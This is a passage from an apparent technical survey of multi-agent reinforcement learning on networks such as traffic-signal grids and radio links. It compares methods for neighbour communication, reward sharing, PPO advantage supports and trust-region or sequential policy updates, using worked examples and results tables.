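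Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the busier Hangzhou pattern. Without the attention and memory layers that process neighbours' states, learning quickly settled on a much worse policy. Without neighbours' actions in the critic, learning was slower and less stable. This fits the idea that knowing neighbours' states improves observation and knowing their actions reduces non-stationarity. The first variant removed attention and memory together, so their separate effects are unclear. The tests also leave out NeurComm, so they don't show whether CoordLight's messages work better than NeurComm's.

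### Several hops within one step

Many methods rely on global information during training, which may be impossible to collect over short-range radio links. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) removes that requirement. At every step, each agent passes its observation through K rounds of graph attention with its neighbours, then feeds the result and its own observation to its actor and critic. Agents also average the parameters of their attention networks with their neighbours and learn to keep their summaries of the team similar. If there is no shared reward, they can estimate the team's average reward by consensus.

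In StarCraft battles with a normal sight range, the method won about as often as methods with central critics, or more often. On a map with 25 agents, it won 95.3% of battles, while the best central method won 100%, according to earlier publications. Shaik and colleagues then cut the sight range from 9 units to 4 and varied the number of rounds. The table gives win rates in percent, where N is the number of agents.

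| Map | Agents | 1 round | N/2 rounds | N rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h vs 8z | 6 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

One round of messages was nearly enough, and the gains from more rounds were smaller than the standard deviations, which were 8 to 10 points on the first map and about 3 on the second. But even with the shorter range, each agent was linked to about half of its team at the end of an episode, so one round reached many more agents than it would on a long street, where a crossing has only two neighbours.

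In a test on a simulated running robot with six joints, each joint was an agent that exchanged messages only with adjacent joints. One round of messages gave returns comparable to those of the central methods, three rounds made learning faster, and six gave better returns than the central methods.

Shaik and colleagues also compared attention with plain averaging. On the 6h vs 8z map, attention was better for every number of rounds. On two other maps, attention was better with one round but averaging did as well with N/2 or N, so how an agent weighted its neighbours' messages mattered more when it received them only once.

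The number of values sent per step is the number of rounds K times the number of directed links times the message length. A 5 × 5 grid has 80 directed links, so with messages of 128 numbers, each round sends 10,240 numbers. Information needs eight rounds to travel between opposite corners, which brings the total to about 82,000 numbers per step. In this model, all the rounds finish within one time step, so distant information arrives without delay. NeurComm exchanges messages only once per step, so it sends less, but distant information arrives late.

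### Estimating a neighbour's action

Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, give the critic estimates of neighbours' actions, so agents don't need to share their actions during training. Two robot arms lift an object together and receive a shared reward for raising it and keeping it level. During training, each arm can read the other's joint angles but not its commands. A small network estimates the other arm's command from these angles, and the critic takes this estimate as an input. The actor uses only its own arm's angles, so the arms don't need to communicate when they act.

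Luo and colleagues train the network that produces the estimate to output commands that raise the critic's value. This update does not compare the output with what the other arm did, so the estimate is not a prediction in the usual sense. The critic also receives the joint angles from which the estimate is computed, so at any given moment the estimate adds no new information. If the other arm changes its policy, the same angles lead to a different command, but the estimate does not directly reflect the change.

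The method still succeeded in eight of ten training runs, the same number as a single learner that controlled both arms, though it learned more slowly at first. Both policies also lifted the object with two real arms without squeezing it or pulling it apart. But the tests did not include a version without the estimate, so the shared reward and the visible joint angles may have been enough on their own. Training the network on a neighbour's observed actions, an option in Lowe and colleagues' critic, would make the estimate track the neighbour's changes, but it requires seeing those actions at least some of the time.

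### Delayed messages

In NeurComm, each hop delays a message by one step. In real networks, delays may differ between neighbours and change over time. *CoDe* (2025) warns that messages delayed in this way can mislead agents so much that they perform worse than without communication. Its method combines messages according to their age and the sender's longer-term intentions, which stay useful for longer than a single observation.

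Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, compare a late message with two alternatives. Its gain is the difference in expected return between having the message and having none. Its delay cost measures how far the late message shifts the receiver's choice of action away from what a timely message would produce. They prove that the return lost to delay is at most

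2R/(1−γ) · E[ Σ γ^t √(D_t/2) ]

where R is the largest possible size of a reward and D_t is the KL divergence between the action probabilities with the timely message and those with the late one. The bound is loose. Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.9, and a late message shifts a crossing's probability of choosing the main road from 0.5 to 0.6 in every step. D_t is then about 0.02, and the bound is about 20, which is as large as the whole range of possible returns. It does imply that a late message costs nothing if it leads to the same choice, as it may when queues change slowly.

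One method scores each possible sender by the gain from its message minus a multiple of the delay cost, and an agent requests a message only when the predicted score is positive. Senders include predictions of their future observations so that the message is less out of date when it arrives. In simulated navigation, pursuit and StarCraft tasks with random delays, the method performed better on average than the other communication methods. But this rule can reject useful messages, because the agent can't get the message on time and a late one with a positive gain is worth using even if its delay cost is high. Training also requires a critic that uses other agents' observations and actions, which neighbours alone can't provide on a large network.

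### Lost links and limited bandwidth

If a message doesn't arrive, an agent needs something to use in its place. In NeurComm, agents wait a fixed time for messages and then act, so they may use an old value. CoordLight replaces missing data with zeros and excludes them from the attention weights, because a zero could otherwise mean an empty road. CoordLight's robustness test covered faulty sensors, not lost messages. Errors of 10 to 30 metres in the position of the nearest moving vehicle increased travel times by at most about 2.3%.

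Message size matters most when agents send often or share a radio channel. In the platoon task, a NeurComm message contains three numbers for the vehicle's state, four action probabilities (the fingerprint) and 64 memory values. At 32 bits per value and ten messages per second, each vehicle sends about 23 kilobits per second, compared with 1.3 if it sent only the fingerprint. The difference is small for a few vehicles but becomes large if hundreds share a channel.

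In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024) compress messages into short binary strings. Different types of robot have their own encoders and decoders, so a drone with a camera can send useful information to a ground robot without one. The robots learn the code during training, along with their policies. The teams used 200 times fewer bits per round than with earlier methods and performed better. When the signal was only about twice as strong as the noise, performance fell by only 4.57% compared with a perfect channel. Training used a central critic that sees the whole team, so the savings apply to messages sent while acting.

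## Sharing rewards with neighbours

Better information does not help an agent that learns from the wrong objective. Suppose 20 crossings stand on a one-way ring road, and each can give the ring traffic a long or a short green light. A long green raises a crossing's own reward by 2 because its queue clears, but lowers the next crossing's reward by 3 because the vehicles arrive there together. Whatever the others do, a crossing that learns from its own reward gains 2 by choosing the long green. If they all choose it, each gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get if they all chose the short green. The harm to the next crossing is an externality, an effect of an agent's action on other agents' rewards that its own reward does not reflect.

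No crossing gains by switching alone, so the harmful policy is stable, even if every crossing knows all the queues, policies and actions on the ring. The designer wants the agents to solve a networked multi-agent MDP, but because each agent learns from its own reward, they face a networked Markov game instead. Sharing rewards can fix this problem, but it can't help the two crossings stuck on plan b, which already receive the same payoff and fail because of where their learning starts.

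Radio networks have externalities too. Liu, Wei and Ying (2022), in *Scalable and Sample Efficient Distributed Policy Gradient Algorithms in Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, give the example of links that choose their transmission power. Link i's reward is

r_i = log(1 + p_i G_ii / (Σ p_j G_ji + σ_i)) − u_i p_i

where p_i is its power, G_ji is how strongly link j's signal reaches link i's receiver, σ_i is noise and u_i is the price of power. The sum runs over i's neighbours. Suppose there are two links, power is free, each link's own gain is 1, the gain between them is 0.5, and the noise is 0.1. If both transmit at power 1, each has a reward of 0.98. If they took turns, each would average 1.20. But a link that counts only its own reward always gains by raising its power, so both transmit all the time.

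### Scaling rewards by distance

A simple remedy is to add other agents' rewards to each agent's own, with less weight for agents farther away. Chu and colleagues replace agent i's reward at each step with

r̃_i = Σ_j α^(d_ij) r_j

where d_ij is the number of links between agents i and j, and the spatial discount factor α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 each agent is selfish, and at α = 1 every agent pursues the team's total. On the ring road, a long green changes a crossing's adjusted reward by 2 − 3α, so the crossings choose the short green once α exceeds 2/3. Below that threshold, sharing doesn't change what they do.

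Chu and colleagues tried α = 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 for each method, and the table gives the best value. Only the first three of the six methods exchange messages when acting.

| Task | NeurComm | CommNet | DIAL | IA2C | FPrint | ConseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Monaco | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Catch-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
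| Slow-down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each agent can see. Agents that receive messages get delayed information about the whole network, so their critics can learn to predict the team's return. Agents that receive no messages see only their neighbourhood, so distant rewards look like noise to them. Discounting distant rewards also reduces non-stationarity, because those rewards depend on the changing policies of distant agents. α mattered little in the easy catch-up task and much more in the others.

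Even the lower values of α give a lot of weight to other agents' rewards. With α = 0.9 on the 5 × 5 grid, a corner crossing's own reward makes up only 6% of the total weight, and the reward at the opposite corner still counts 0.43 times as much as the crossing's own. Chu and colleagues argue that α must stay high so that the discounted problem resembles the original one. They tried no value below 0.6, so the table doesn't show how well a selfish agent would have done. A good α doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since IA2C's crashes in the slow-down tests happened at its best value, 0.8.

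Spatial discounting is also why Chu and colleagues' offline training needs rewards from the whole network. On a live 5 × 5 grid, a reward would have to travel up to eight hops to reach every crossing that uses it. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) still uses spatial discounting to adjust the rewards of agents that control traffic signals and route emergency vehicles.

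### Learning how much to share

A single α treats all neighbours alike at all times. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, let the agents learn the weights instead. In their method, LToS, agent i gives a share w_ij of its reward to each neighbour j and keeps w_ii for itself. Its shares must sum to 1. Each agent then learns from the shaped reward

r_i^w = Σ_j w_ji r_j

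where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours. Since every agent gives away exactly what it earns, the shaped rewards add up to the same total as the original ones.

On the ring road, suppose each crossing keeps a share k of its reward and sends the rest upstream, to the crossing that causes its delays. A long green is then worth 2k − 3(1−k), which is negative if k is below 0.6. If each crossing instead splits the rest equally between both neighbours, the value is negative only if k is below 0.43, because half of the shared reward goes to a crossing that doesn't affect it.

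LToS has two levels of learning. Each agent's low-level policy π_i chooses actions that maximize its shaped reward. Its high-level policy φ_i chooses the shares, aiming to maximize the total reward of the whole network:

max over φ of J(π*(φ))

Here φ stands for all the high-level policies together, J is the total return, and π*(φ) is the joint policy that the agents reach when they learn from the rewards that φ produces.

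At each step, neighbours exchange observations, choose their shares and tell each other what they chose. Each agent acts on its observation and the shares it has been promised, then neighbours exchange rewards. During an update, an agent computes how its estimated value would change if each incoming share were larger. It sends this gradient to the neighbour that sets the share, which uses it to adjust its high-level policy. Training therefore uses only exchanges between neighbours, but agents still need to exchange observations and shares during execution.

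The shares add a new source of non-stationarity, because changing them changes the reward the low-level policy learns from. Yi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the low-level policy the incoming shares as an input and updating the high-level policy rarely and in small steps. They prove that the shaped values add up to the value of the network's total reward, but not that the two levels of learning converge. Their updates use only a first-order approximation of how the shares affect what the low-level policies learn.

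LToS was tested on three tasks, with results averaged over five training runs. The first, prisoner, puts two agents near the middle of a corridor that has a goal in the middle and one at each end. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and if both agents head for the middle, only one gets the reward there. Each agent does better individually by heading for the middle, but both would do better if each went to its own end. Both agents observe everything. Independent Q-learning settled on the middle goal, with a return of about 0.5 out of a possible 1. DGN, a Q-learning method that uses graph attention over neighbours' observations, did the same, so the extra information made no difference. LToS quickly reached the best return, as did a single learner controlling both agents. In the learned scheme, one agent initially gave its whole reward to the other, so the recipient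 no longer gained by reaching a goal before the giver.

In the jungle task, 20 agents move around a 30 × 30 grid with 12 pieces of food. An agent receives a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, which receives −4. The traffic task covers a 6 × 6 grid and a 33-crossing network from Shenzhen. The table gives the average reward per step in the jungle, where higher is better, and the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each crossing, where lower is better. LToS uses DGN for its low-level policy, so the DGN row shows the result without reward sharing. In LIO, agents learn to give each other extra rewards, and QMIX trains a central value function.

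| Method | Jungle | 6 × 6 grid | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| DGN | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| DGN with fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| NeurComm | −0.05 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| ConseNet | −0.04 | 0.78 | 7.63 |
| Intention propagation | 0.63 | 4.67 | 5.52 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 | 19.74 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

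Fixed shares barely changed DGN's results, so nearly all of the gain came from letting the shares vary. On the grid, most crossings kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, and least during the heavier one. This makes sense if a crossing's decisions harm its neighbours more when roads are full.

The comparison with NeurComm is less convincing. Yi and colleagues ran NeurComm with α = 0.1 in both traffic networks, to match the amount of sharing in LToS at the start of training. Chu and colleagues had found α = 1 best for NeurComm in their own traffic tasks, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap. The jungle is also a poor fit for NeurComm, because each agent's neighbours are the three agents closest to it, and these keep changing.

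### Which rewards an agent needs

A weight on every neighbour's reward, learned or fixed, is not always necessary, because an agent's gradient depends only on rewards that its action can change. Liu and colleagues give an exact result for networks where only rewards link neighbouring agents. The gradient of the network's average return for agent i is then

∇_i J = 1/(1−γ) · E[ (1/n) Σ_{j∈N_i} Q_j ∇ log π_i(a_i|s_i) ]

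and each Q_j depends only on the states and actions of j and its neighbours. Unlike a truncated critic, this formula has no truncation error. It applies to the radio links, whose power levels change only through their own choices, but not to crossings, whose queues flow into one another. In the model of Dai and colleagues, where policies also depend on the parameters of agents up to κ_p hops away, an agent needs rewards from up to κ_p + 1 hops. Its parameters change the actions of agents κ_p hops away, and those actions change the rewards of their direct neighbours.

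*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument that lets Scalable Actor Critic leave out distant critics. Agent i can leave out even a nearby agent's reward at any step where agent i's action doesn't affect that agent's expected future reward. Two cars on a collision course need each other's rewards, but not those of cars elsewhere on the road. The method estimates which agents' rewards to include from the attention weights of a learned critic, and this set can change at every step. The critic takes in every agent's state and action, so training needs global information.

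Leaving out irrelevant rewards helps because each one adds noise to an agent's gradient. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) describe the variance of this gradient as growing roughly linearly with team size. That is correct if the errors in different agents' advantages are uncorrelated. Their upper bound allows for any correlation and grows with the square of team size when the variances are equal. In their experiments, removing or scaling down irrelevant agents' terms mostly avoided the spikes in gradient variance that occurred with the full team reward.

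### Neighbourhood advantages

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, ask how many neighbours an agent should count in proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of steps and uses it for several updates. Like importance-weighted replay, it multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the action's new probability divided by its old one. It also clips the ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, to discourage large policy changes. Other agents can therefore enter an agent's update in two places:

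A_i = Σ_{j∈S_i} r_j − b_i

w_i = Π_{j∈T_i} ρ_j

Here b_i is a baseline and ρ_j is agent j's ratio. The advantage support S_i is the set of agents whose rewards agent i adds up, and the ratio support T_i is the set of agents whose ratios it multiplies. Independent PPO uses only the agent's own reward and ratio. MAPPO, a widely used method with a central critic, uses the whole team's reward and the agent's own ratio.

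If agent i uses only its own ratio, its expected gradient at the start of an update is the sum of E[r_j ∇ log π_i(a_i)] over the agents j in S_i. Leaving out an agent whose reward depends on i's action biases the gradient by removing a needed term, while including an unaffected agent only adds noise.

Suppose a crossing picks each of two signals half the time, and one of them raises the total reward by 1. The crossing learns from a sum of rewards, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The true gradient is 0.25, and each reward in the sum adds 0.25 to the variance of a one-step estimate. To bring the noise down to the size of the gradient, the crossing has to average over 20 steps if it sums five rewards and 784 steps if it sums 196.

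Zhao and Li conclude that the gradient estimate has the smallest mean squared error when S_i contains exactly the agents that i's action affects. This is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail when an effect is weak. Suppose the crossing's signal changes one neighbour's reward by only 0.1. Leaving that neighbour out causes a squared bias of 0.000625, while including it adds variance of 0.25 divided by the number of steps averaged, so leaving it out gives the smaller error with fewer than 400 steps. On one-way streets, the right set is the crossing itself and those downstream, whose rewards it affects. Spatial discounting does not account for this because it weights both directions equally.

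### Four games

Zhao and Li tested the advantage support in four simulated games where they knew exactly which agents affected which others. They trained with PPO and averaged the results over five runs. The radius is the number of hops within which an agent adds up rewards.

| Game | How one agent's choice affects others | Final team return |
|---|---|---|
| Directed dilemma | It harms the next two agents on a ring | −159 at radius 0, +158 at radius 1 or more |
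| Dense pairwise | Each pair of neighbours receives the same payoff | Nearly flat, best at radius 0 or 1 |
| Local congestion | Neighbours that choose the same resource split its value | Nearly flat, best at radius 0 or 1 |
| Block community | Each pair within a block of five receives the same payoff | Nearly flat, best at radius 0 or 1 |

The directed dilemma works like the ring road. An agent's reward is the value of its own action minus three times the nuisance from its two predecessors, so its reward doesn't include the nuisance it causes. Independent learners all choose the harmful action. Sharing rewards within a radius of 1 is enough to reach the best outcome, even though the harm extends two hops, because counting half of the harm already makes the harmful action unattractive.

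In the two games with pairwise payoffs, selfish learning works because an agent's change of action changes its partner's payoff by the same amount as its own. The team's total therefore changes by twice as much as the agent's own reward, so the selfish gradient points in the same direction as the team gradient and is half its size.

The congestion result depends more on the payoffs. Suppose two neighbours can choose between resources worth 10 and 4. If both choose the better one, each gets 5, and selfish agents would both stay because moving would earn only 4. The team then earns 10, when it could earn 14 if one of them moved. If the second resource were worth 6, one of them would move without sharing rewards. Zhao and Li's flat curve therefore doesn't mean that sharing rewards is unnecessary in every congestion problem.

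### A simulated network of 196 crossings

Zhao and Li also trained PPO agents on a simulated 28 × 7 grid of Manhattan crossings. Every 10 seconds, each crossing chose its next green phase from its own local measurements. The crossing's reward combined average speed, queue length, waiting time and pressure (the difference between incoming and outgoing traffic). All agents shared one policy network, and each used only its own ratio. The experiments differed only in the advantage support. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs, taken from the last 20% of training. The clip fraction is the share of ratios that PPO clipped.

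| Rewards in the advantage | Team return | Average queue | Average wait (s) | Clip fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own only | 1,652.8 ± 4.5 | 6.77 ± 0.04 | 298.0 ± 47.1 | 0.014 |
| Within 1 hop | 1,663.7 ± 7.5 | 6.68 ± 0.21 | 275.9 ± 57.7 | 0.016 |
| Within 2 hops | 1,663.8 ± 6.0 | 6.50 ± 0.06 | 258.6 ± 45.4 | 0.016 |
| All 196 crossings | 1,068.1 ± 7.5 | 15.62 ± 0.23 | 968.9 ± 48.7 | 0.000 |

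Agents that used the whole team's reward barely learned, and their queues were more than twice as long. The three local versions performed similarly. Counting direct neighbours raised the return by only 0.7% over independent learning, and the differences in waiting time were smaller than the variation between runs. A second set of runs repeated only these two settings, and the advantage of counting direct neighbours shrank from 11 points of return to 3. Counting neighbours within two hops shortened queues by 4%, which may be a real gain, but the second set did not repeat that setting.

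Zhao and Li suggest that independent learning does well because a crossing's own queue already reflects most of what its signal does. The pressure term may also help, because it makes a crossing's reward depend on traffic on its outgoing roads. The team reward failed, which fits the noise argument, and the clip fraction of zero shows that the policies hardly changed. It may also have failed because a critic has trouble predicting the return of 196 crossings.

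These results seem to conflict with those of Chu and colleagues, who found that weights close to the team's reward worked best. But their networks had at most 28 crossings, which keeps the noise lower, and their reward counted only queues. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect of size. Drones trained on individual rewards performed about equally well as the grid grew, but those trained on a shared reward failed to learn on large grids.

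### Multiplying neighbours' ratios

An agent could also bring in its neighbours through the ratio. Zhao and Li prove that at the start of an update, the expected gradient depends only on the product of two matrices, which record the ratio supports and the advantage supports. Multiplying neighbours' ratios therefore adds nothing that summing their rewards can't provide. But it adds much more noise once the policies have moved, because the variance of the product is

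Π_{j∈T_i} (1 + χ_j²) − 1

where χ_j² measures how far agent j's policy has moved since the data were collected. If every agent moves its probability of one of two actions from 0.5 to 0.55, χ_j² is 0.01. The variance is then 0.05 for five agents and 6.0 for 196.

On the traffic network, multiplying the ratios of agents up to two hops away made no clear difference, with returns between 1,650 and 1,660. Multiplying all 196 ratios cut the return to about 1,071, whether the advantage included direct neighbours or only the agent itself. In the small games with cautious updates, the joint ratio did as well as individual ratios up to 160 agents, but did 4 to 8% worse at 320. Designers can therefore share rewards between neighbours and still let each agent limit its own policy change.

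### Whether shared rewards change the goal

A common objection to these methods is that an agent with a modified reward solves a different problem. Yi and colleagues raise it against several earlier methods that add incentives or penalties, and Freed and colleagues warn that a badly designed reward can make agents selfish when they should cooperate. The objection applies to spatial discounting. Suppose an action raises the reward at the agent's own crossing by 2 but lowers the reward at a crossing four links away by 3. At α = 0.9 the agent counts the distant loss as 1.97, so it takes the harmful action. At α = 0.95 it counts the loss as 2.44 and does not take the action.

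Yi and colleagues correctly reply that LToS leaves the total reward unchanged, but that alone doesn't make the agents pursue the total. If the two radio links gave each other their entire rewards, the total would stay the same for every choice of power. Link 1's reward would then depend only on link 2's rate, so link 1 would lower its power to avoid interfering, and link 2 would do the same. Both would stop transmitting and earn no reward. If each link gave away half of its reward, both would receive half of the total, so each would do best by maximizing the total. LToS depends on the high-level policies finding shares that align each agent's reward with the total in this way.

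Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, for some function Φ of the state. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, recalls the classic result that this leaves the best policies unchanged, because over a whole run the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. For the same reason, this shaping can't fix an externality. If each crossing on the ring road received such a bonus, the long green would still be its best choice. To fix the ring road, a designer has to change which policies are best for the individual agents, while still judging the network by the same total.

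That change also requires information about the neighbours. Akella let three simulated agents each learn a reward bonus from their own observations, without exchanging rewards. They scored −24.2, about the same as independent learners at −23.2, while agents with a central critic scored 1.9. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small task, and the central method scored best while covering the fewest landmarks, even though the task was to reach them. *LOPT* (2023) instead uses a central planner to learn taxes and allowances that make each agent's reward reflect its effects on others. The planner needs access to the whole network's reward.

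The objection applies least to neighbourhood advantages, because an agent can leave out the rewards of agents its action can't affect without changing the expected gradient. On real networks, effects fade with distance instead of stopping at a fixed radius, so some bias remains. Designers can check whether this bias matters by training with the modified rewards and comparing the finished policies on the original total reward, as Chu and colleagues and Zhao and Li did.

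## Slowing, ordering and smoothing policy changes

Agents that share values, messages or rewards still change their policies while their neighbours are learning. Making these changes slower, smaller or sequential mainly reduces non-stationarity. Rewarding agents for random behaviour can also address coordination failure by preventing them from settling on poor joint policies.

### Two learning speeds

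When critics learn faster than actors, their estimates lag less behind the correct values, which shift as the agents' policies change. Suppose a correct value rises by 0.01 per step because the neighbours are learning, and the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and that value each step. The estimate then settles about 0.1 behind. If the actors learn half as fast, the value rises half as fast and the lag halves.

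Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for networks with average reward. Let V be the critics' total squared error, α the actor's step size and β the critic's. After one step, the expected error is at most

(1 − λβ)V + C(β² + βΓ + α²/β)

where λ measures how strongly the critics correct themselves and C is a constant. The β² term is sampling noise. Γ collects the errors that arise because successive data points are correlated and the policies move while the data come in. The drift term, α²/β, is the cost of the moving target. Each step removes a fraction λβ of the old error, so in the long run drift adds an error proportional to α²/β², the squared lag in the example.

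Slower actors reduce the critic's lag but improve their policies less per step. With fixed step sizes α for the actor and β for the critic, the bound on the average squared gradient over T steps contains the terms 1/(αT), β and α²/β². The best compromise sets α proportional to T^(−3/5) and β proportional to T^(−2/5). All three terms then shrink as T^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms, so halving them takes about 5.7 times as many steps. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the critic's step size should be about 16 times the actor's.

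This remedy needs no extra messages, but it only makes the critics more accurate, so it doesn't address coordination failure.

### Limiting how far the joint policy moves

A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. For a single learner, the return of a new policy π' satisfies

J(π') ≥ J(π) + L − C·D

where L is the gain predicted from the old policy's data and D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. The prediction is therefore reliable only near the old policy. The constant C is 4γA/(1−γ)², where A is the largest advantage in size. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1 it is 39,600, which would permit only tiny steps, so practical algorithms replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence.

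Li and colleagues extend the idea to non-stationarity, measuring drift as the largest KL divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies. Agent i's learning is δ_i-stationary if this divergence never exceeds δ_i at any update, and the system is δ-stationary, where δ is the average of the δ_i. Agent i's transition probabilities can then change by at most 2 ln 2 · √δ_i in total variation, and the same limit holds for rewards of size below 1. If crossing 2 raises its probability of plan a from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 and the limit is 0.20, twice the actual change.

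They also bound how much agent i loses over T steps compared with always using the best policy against the others' current behaviour. The bound grows as δ_i^(1/4) · T, so more training doesn't lower the bound on average loss per step. Halving that average bound requires the divergence δ_i to be 16 times smaller.

Limiting the divergence of the joint policy also limits the average of these quantities, so one constraint can replace n separate ones. However, the divergences of independent agents add up. With a limit of 0.01, a single crossing that chooses between two plans with equal probability can raise one probability from 0.5 to about 0.57. If 25 such crossings share the limit equally, each can raise it only to 0.514.

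An equal split also ignores which agents affect each other. Suppose agents i and j affect each other, while agent k affects neither. Equal limits restrict k unnecessarily and allow i and j to disturb each other too much. Li and colleagues call this the trust-region decomposition dilemma. It probably arises because divergence doesn't measure how much a policy change matters to other agents. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the sum of the agents' divergences misestimates the joint divergence, but the sum is exact when the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies.

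Their algorithm, MAMT, learns the split in four steps:

1. It estimates how strongly each pair of agents is linked, by comparing agent i's critic value with and without agent j's action. It drops weak links.
2. Each agent trains models that predict the other agents' actions from its own history. The divergence between these predictions and the others' current policies, weighted by the links, estimates the non-stationarity that the agent faces.
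3. A graph neural network has one node per agent, which holds the agent's observation, action and current limit. Nodes pass messages along the links, and the network learns to predict the total non-stationarity.
4. The algorithm adjusts the limits to raise the agents' values and lower the predicted non-stationarity, with a penalty if the limits exceed the total budget. Each actor then updates its policy within its own limit.

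Li and colleagues tested MAMT on four simulated tasks, and it had the best learning curves on all four. A version with equal limits for every agent did about as well on the two simpler tasks but clearly worse on the two with more agents and changing dependencies. PPO with a central critic, which limits each agent's step separately, helped slightly on one task and hurt performance on another. The estimated non-stationarity fell during training, but this is weak evidence that MAMT reduced it, because the estimate would also fall as the policies settled and the prediction models improved.

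MAMT's messages pass between the nodes of a neural network during central training, and its critics use every agent's observation and action. In a street network, a designer could instead use the known graph of which crossings affect each other. Only its own and its neighbours' policies affect a crossing's next step, so the limit could apply to the total policy divergence within each neighbourhood. On a square grid, at most five crossings would share a limit, however large the network. This would not control the effects of distant agents, which take longer to arrive.

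Duan and colleagues steer policy changes with demonstrations. A large language model writes instructions for one group of agents while the others keep their policies fixed. The model then revises its instructions using measurements of the resulting reward volatility and policy divergence. Each agent learns from the demonstrations and its own experience. The method beat other multi-agent algorithms on simulated city networks.

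### Taking turns

Small steps don't prevent agents from undoing each other's improvements. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. Their picks are random, with averages of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. Each agent may shift its average by up to 1. If they move at the same time, each responds to the other's old policy, so agent 1 moves up to 0.75, agent 2 moves down to −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, the expected reward rises to 0.19. Agent 2 then responds to agent 1's new policy by moving up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to 0.94.

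The general argument splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent, each computed given the actions of the agents earlier in the order. The return of the new joint policy is then at least the old return plus one term for each agent:

J(π') ≥ J(π) + Σ (L_m − C·D_m)

L_m is agent m's expected gain given the updates that earlier agents have already made, and D_m is its own divergence. An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so the return never falls. If the update order is random and every order can occur, all limit points are Nash equilibria. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on the same bound, which becomes tighter as the old and new policies get closer.

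This guarantee covers the Nash gap but does not prevent coordination failure. If both crossings start at p = q = 0.3 and take turns lowering their probabilities to 0.2, the reward rises from 0.67 to 0.68 and then 0.72, and it keeps rising until they settle on plan b, the worse plan. The order of updates can also decide which plan they reach. If p = 0.3, q = 0.4 and each crossing switches fully to its best reply, they reach plan a when crossing 1 goes first and plan b when crossing 2 does.

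Kuba and colleagues turn the argument into two algorithms, HATRPO, which limits the KL divergence, and HAPPO, which uses PPO's clipping. Both reuse one batch of data for all the agents, so taking turns doesn't require more interaction with the environment. The agents must still compute their updates one after another and pass on their policy ratios. The last agent multiplies the ratios of all the earlier ones, so its estimate has high variance in a large network. The theory also assumes that agents see the full state and know the exact joint advantage.

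HATRPO, HAPPO and the baseline MAPPO won every battle on three StarCraft maps. In tests where each agent controlled part of a simulated robot, HATRPO and HAPPO beat independent PPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and the margin widened as the number of agents grew. The two PPO baselines gave all agents the same policy weights, so these tests don't separate the benefit of updating agents in turn from the benefit of giving them different policies.

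*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2025) still updates agents in sequence but divides one total divergence budget unevenly among them. One version repeatedly picks the agent with the largest expected gain per unit of divergence, and another solves for the best split. Both improved HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%. In a game with two reward peaks, equal limits left the agents near the lower peak, while an uneven split let one agent move far enough for the pair to reach the higher one. This doesn't help two crossings at p = q = 0.1, because if only one crossing moves towards *a*, the reward falls however far it goes. The first version also needs more computation, because it tries an update for every remaining agent before each choice. For 25 agents, that can mean 325 trial updates per round instead of 25.

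Agents that don't affect one another can update at the same time. *B2MAPO* (2024) divides agents into as few batches as possible and updates the batches in turn. According to the paper, dependent agents in the same batch bring non-stationarity back, and the dependencies are hard to obtain in practice. In a network, the dependence graph provides them. If payoffs belong to links, as in the two-crossing game, the odd-numbered crossings on a street can update together, then the even-numbered ones. If a crossing's reward depends on all its neighbours, two crossings on either side of it also interact. A street then needs three groups and a square grid needs five, so a 5 × 5 grid takes five turns instead of 25. Over several steps influence spreads further, so the groups are only approximately independent.

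### Different speeds for different agents

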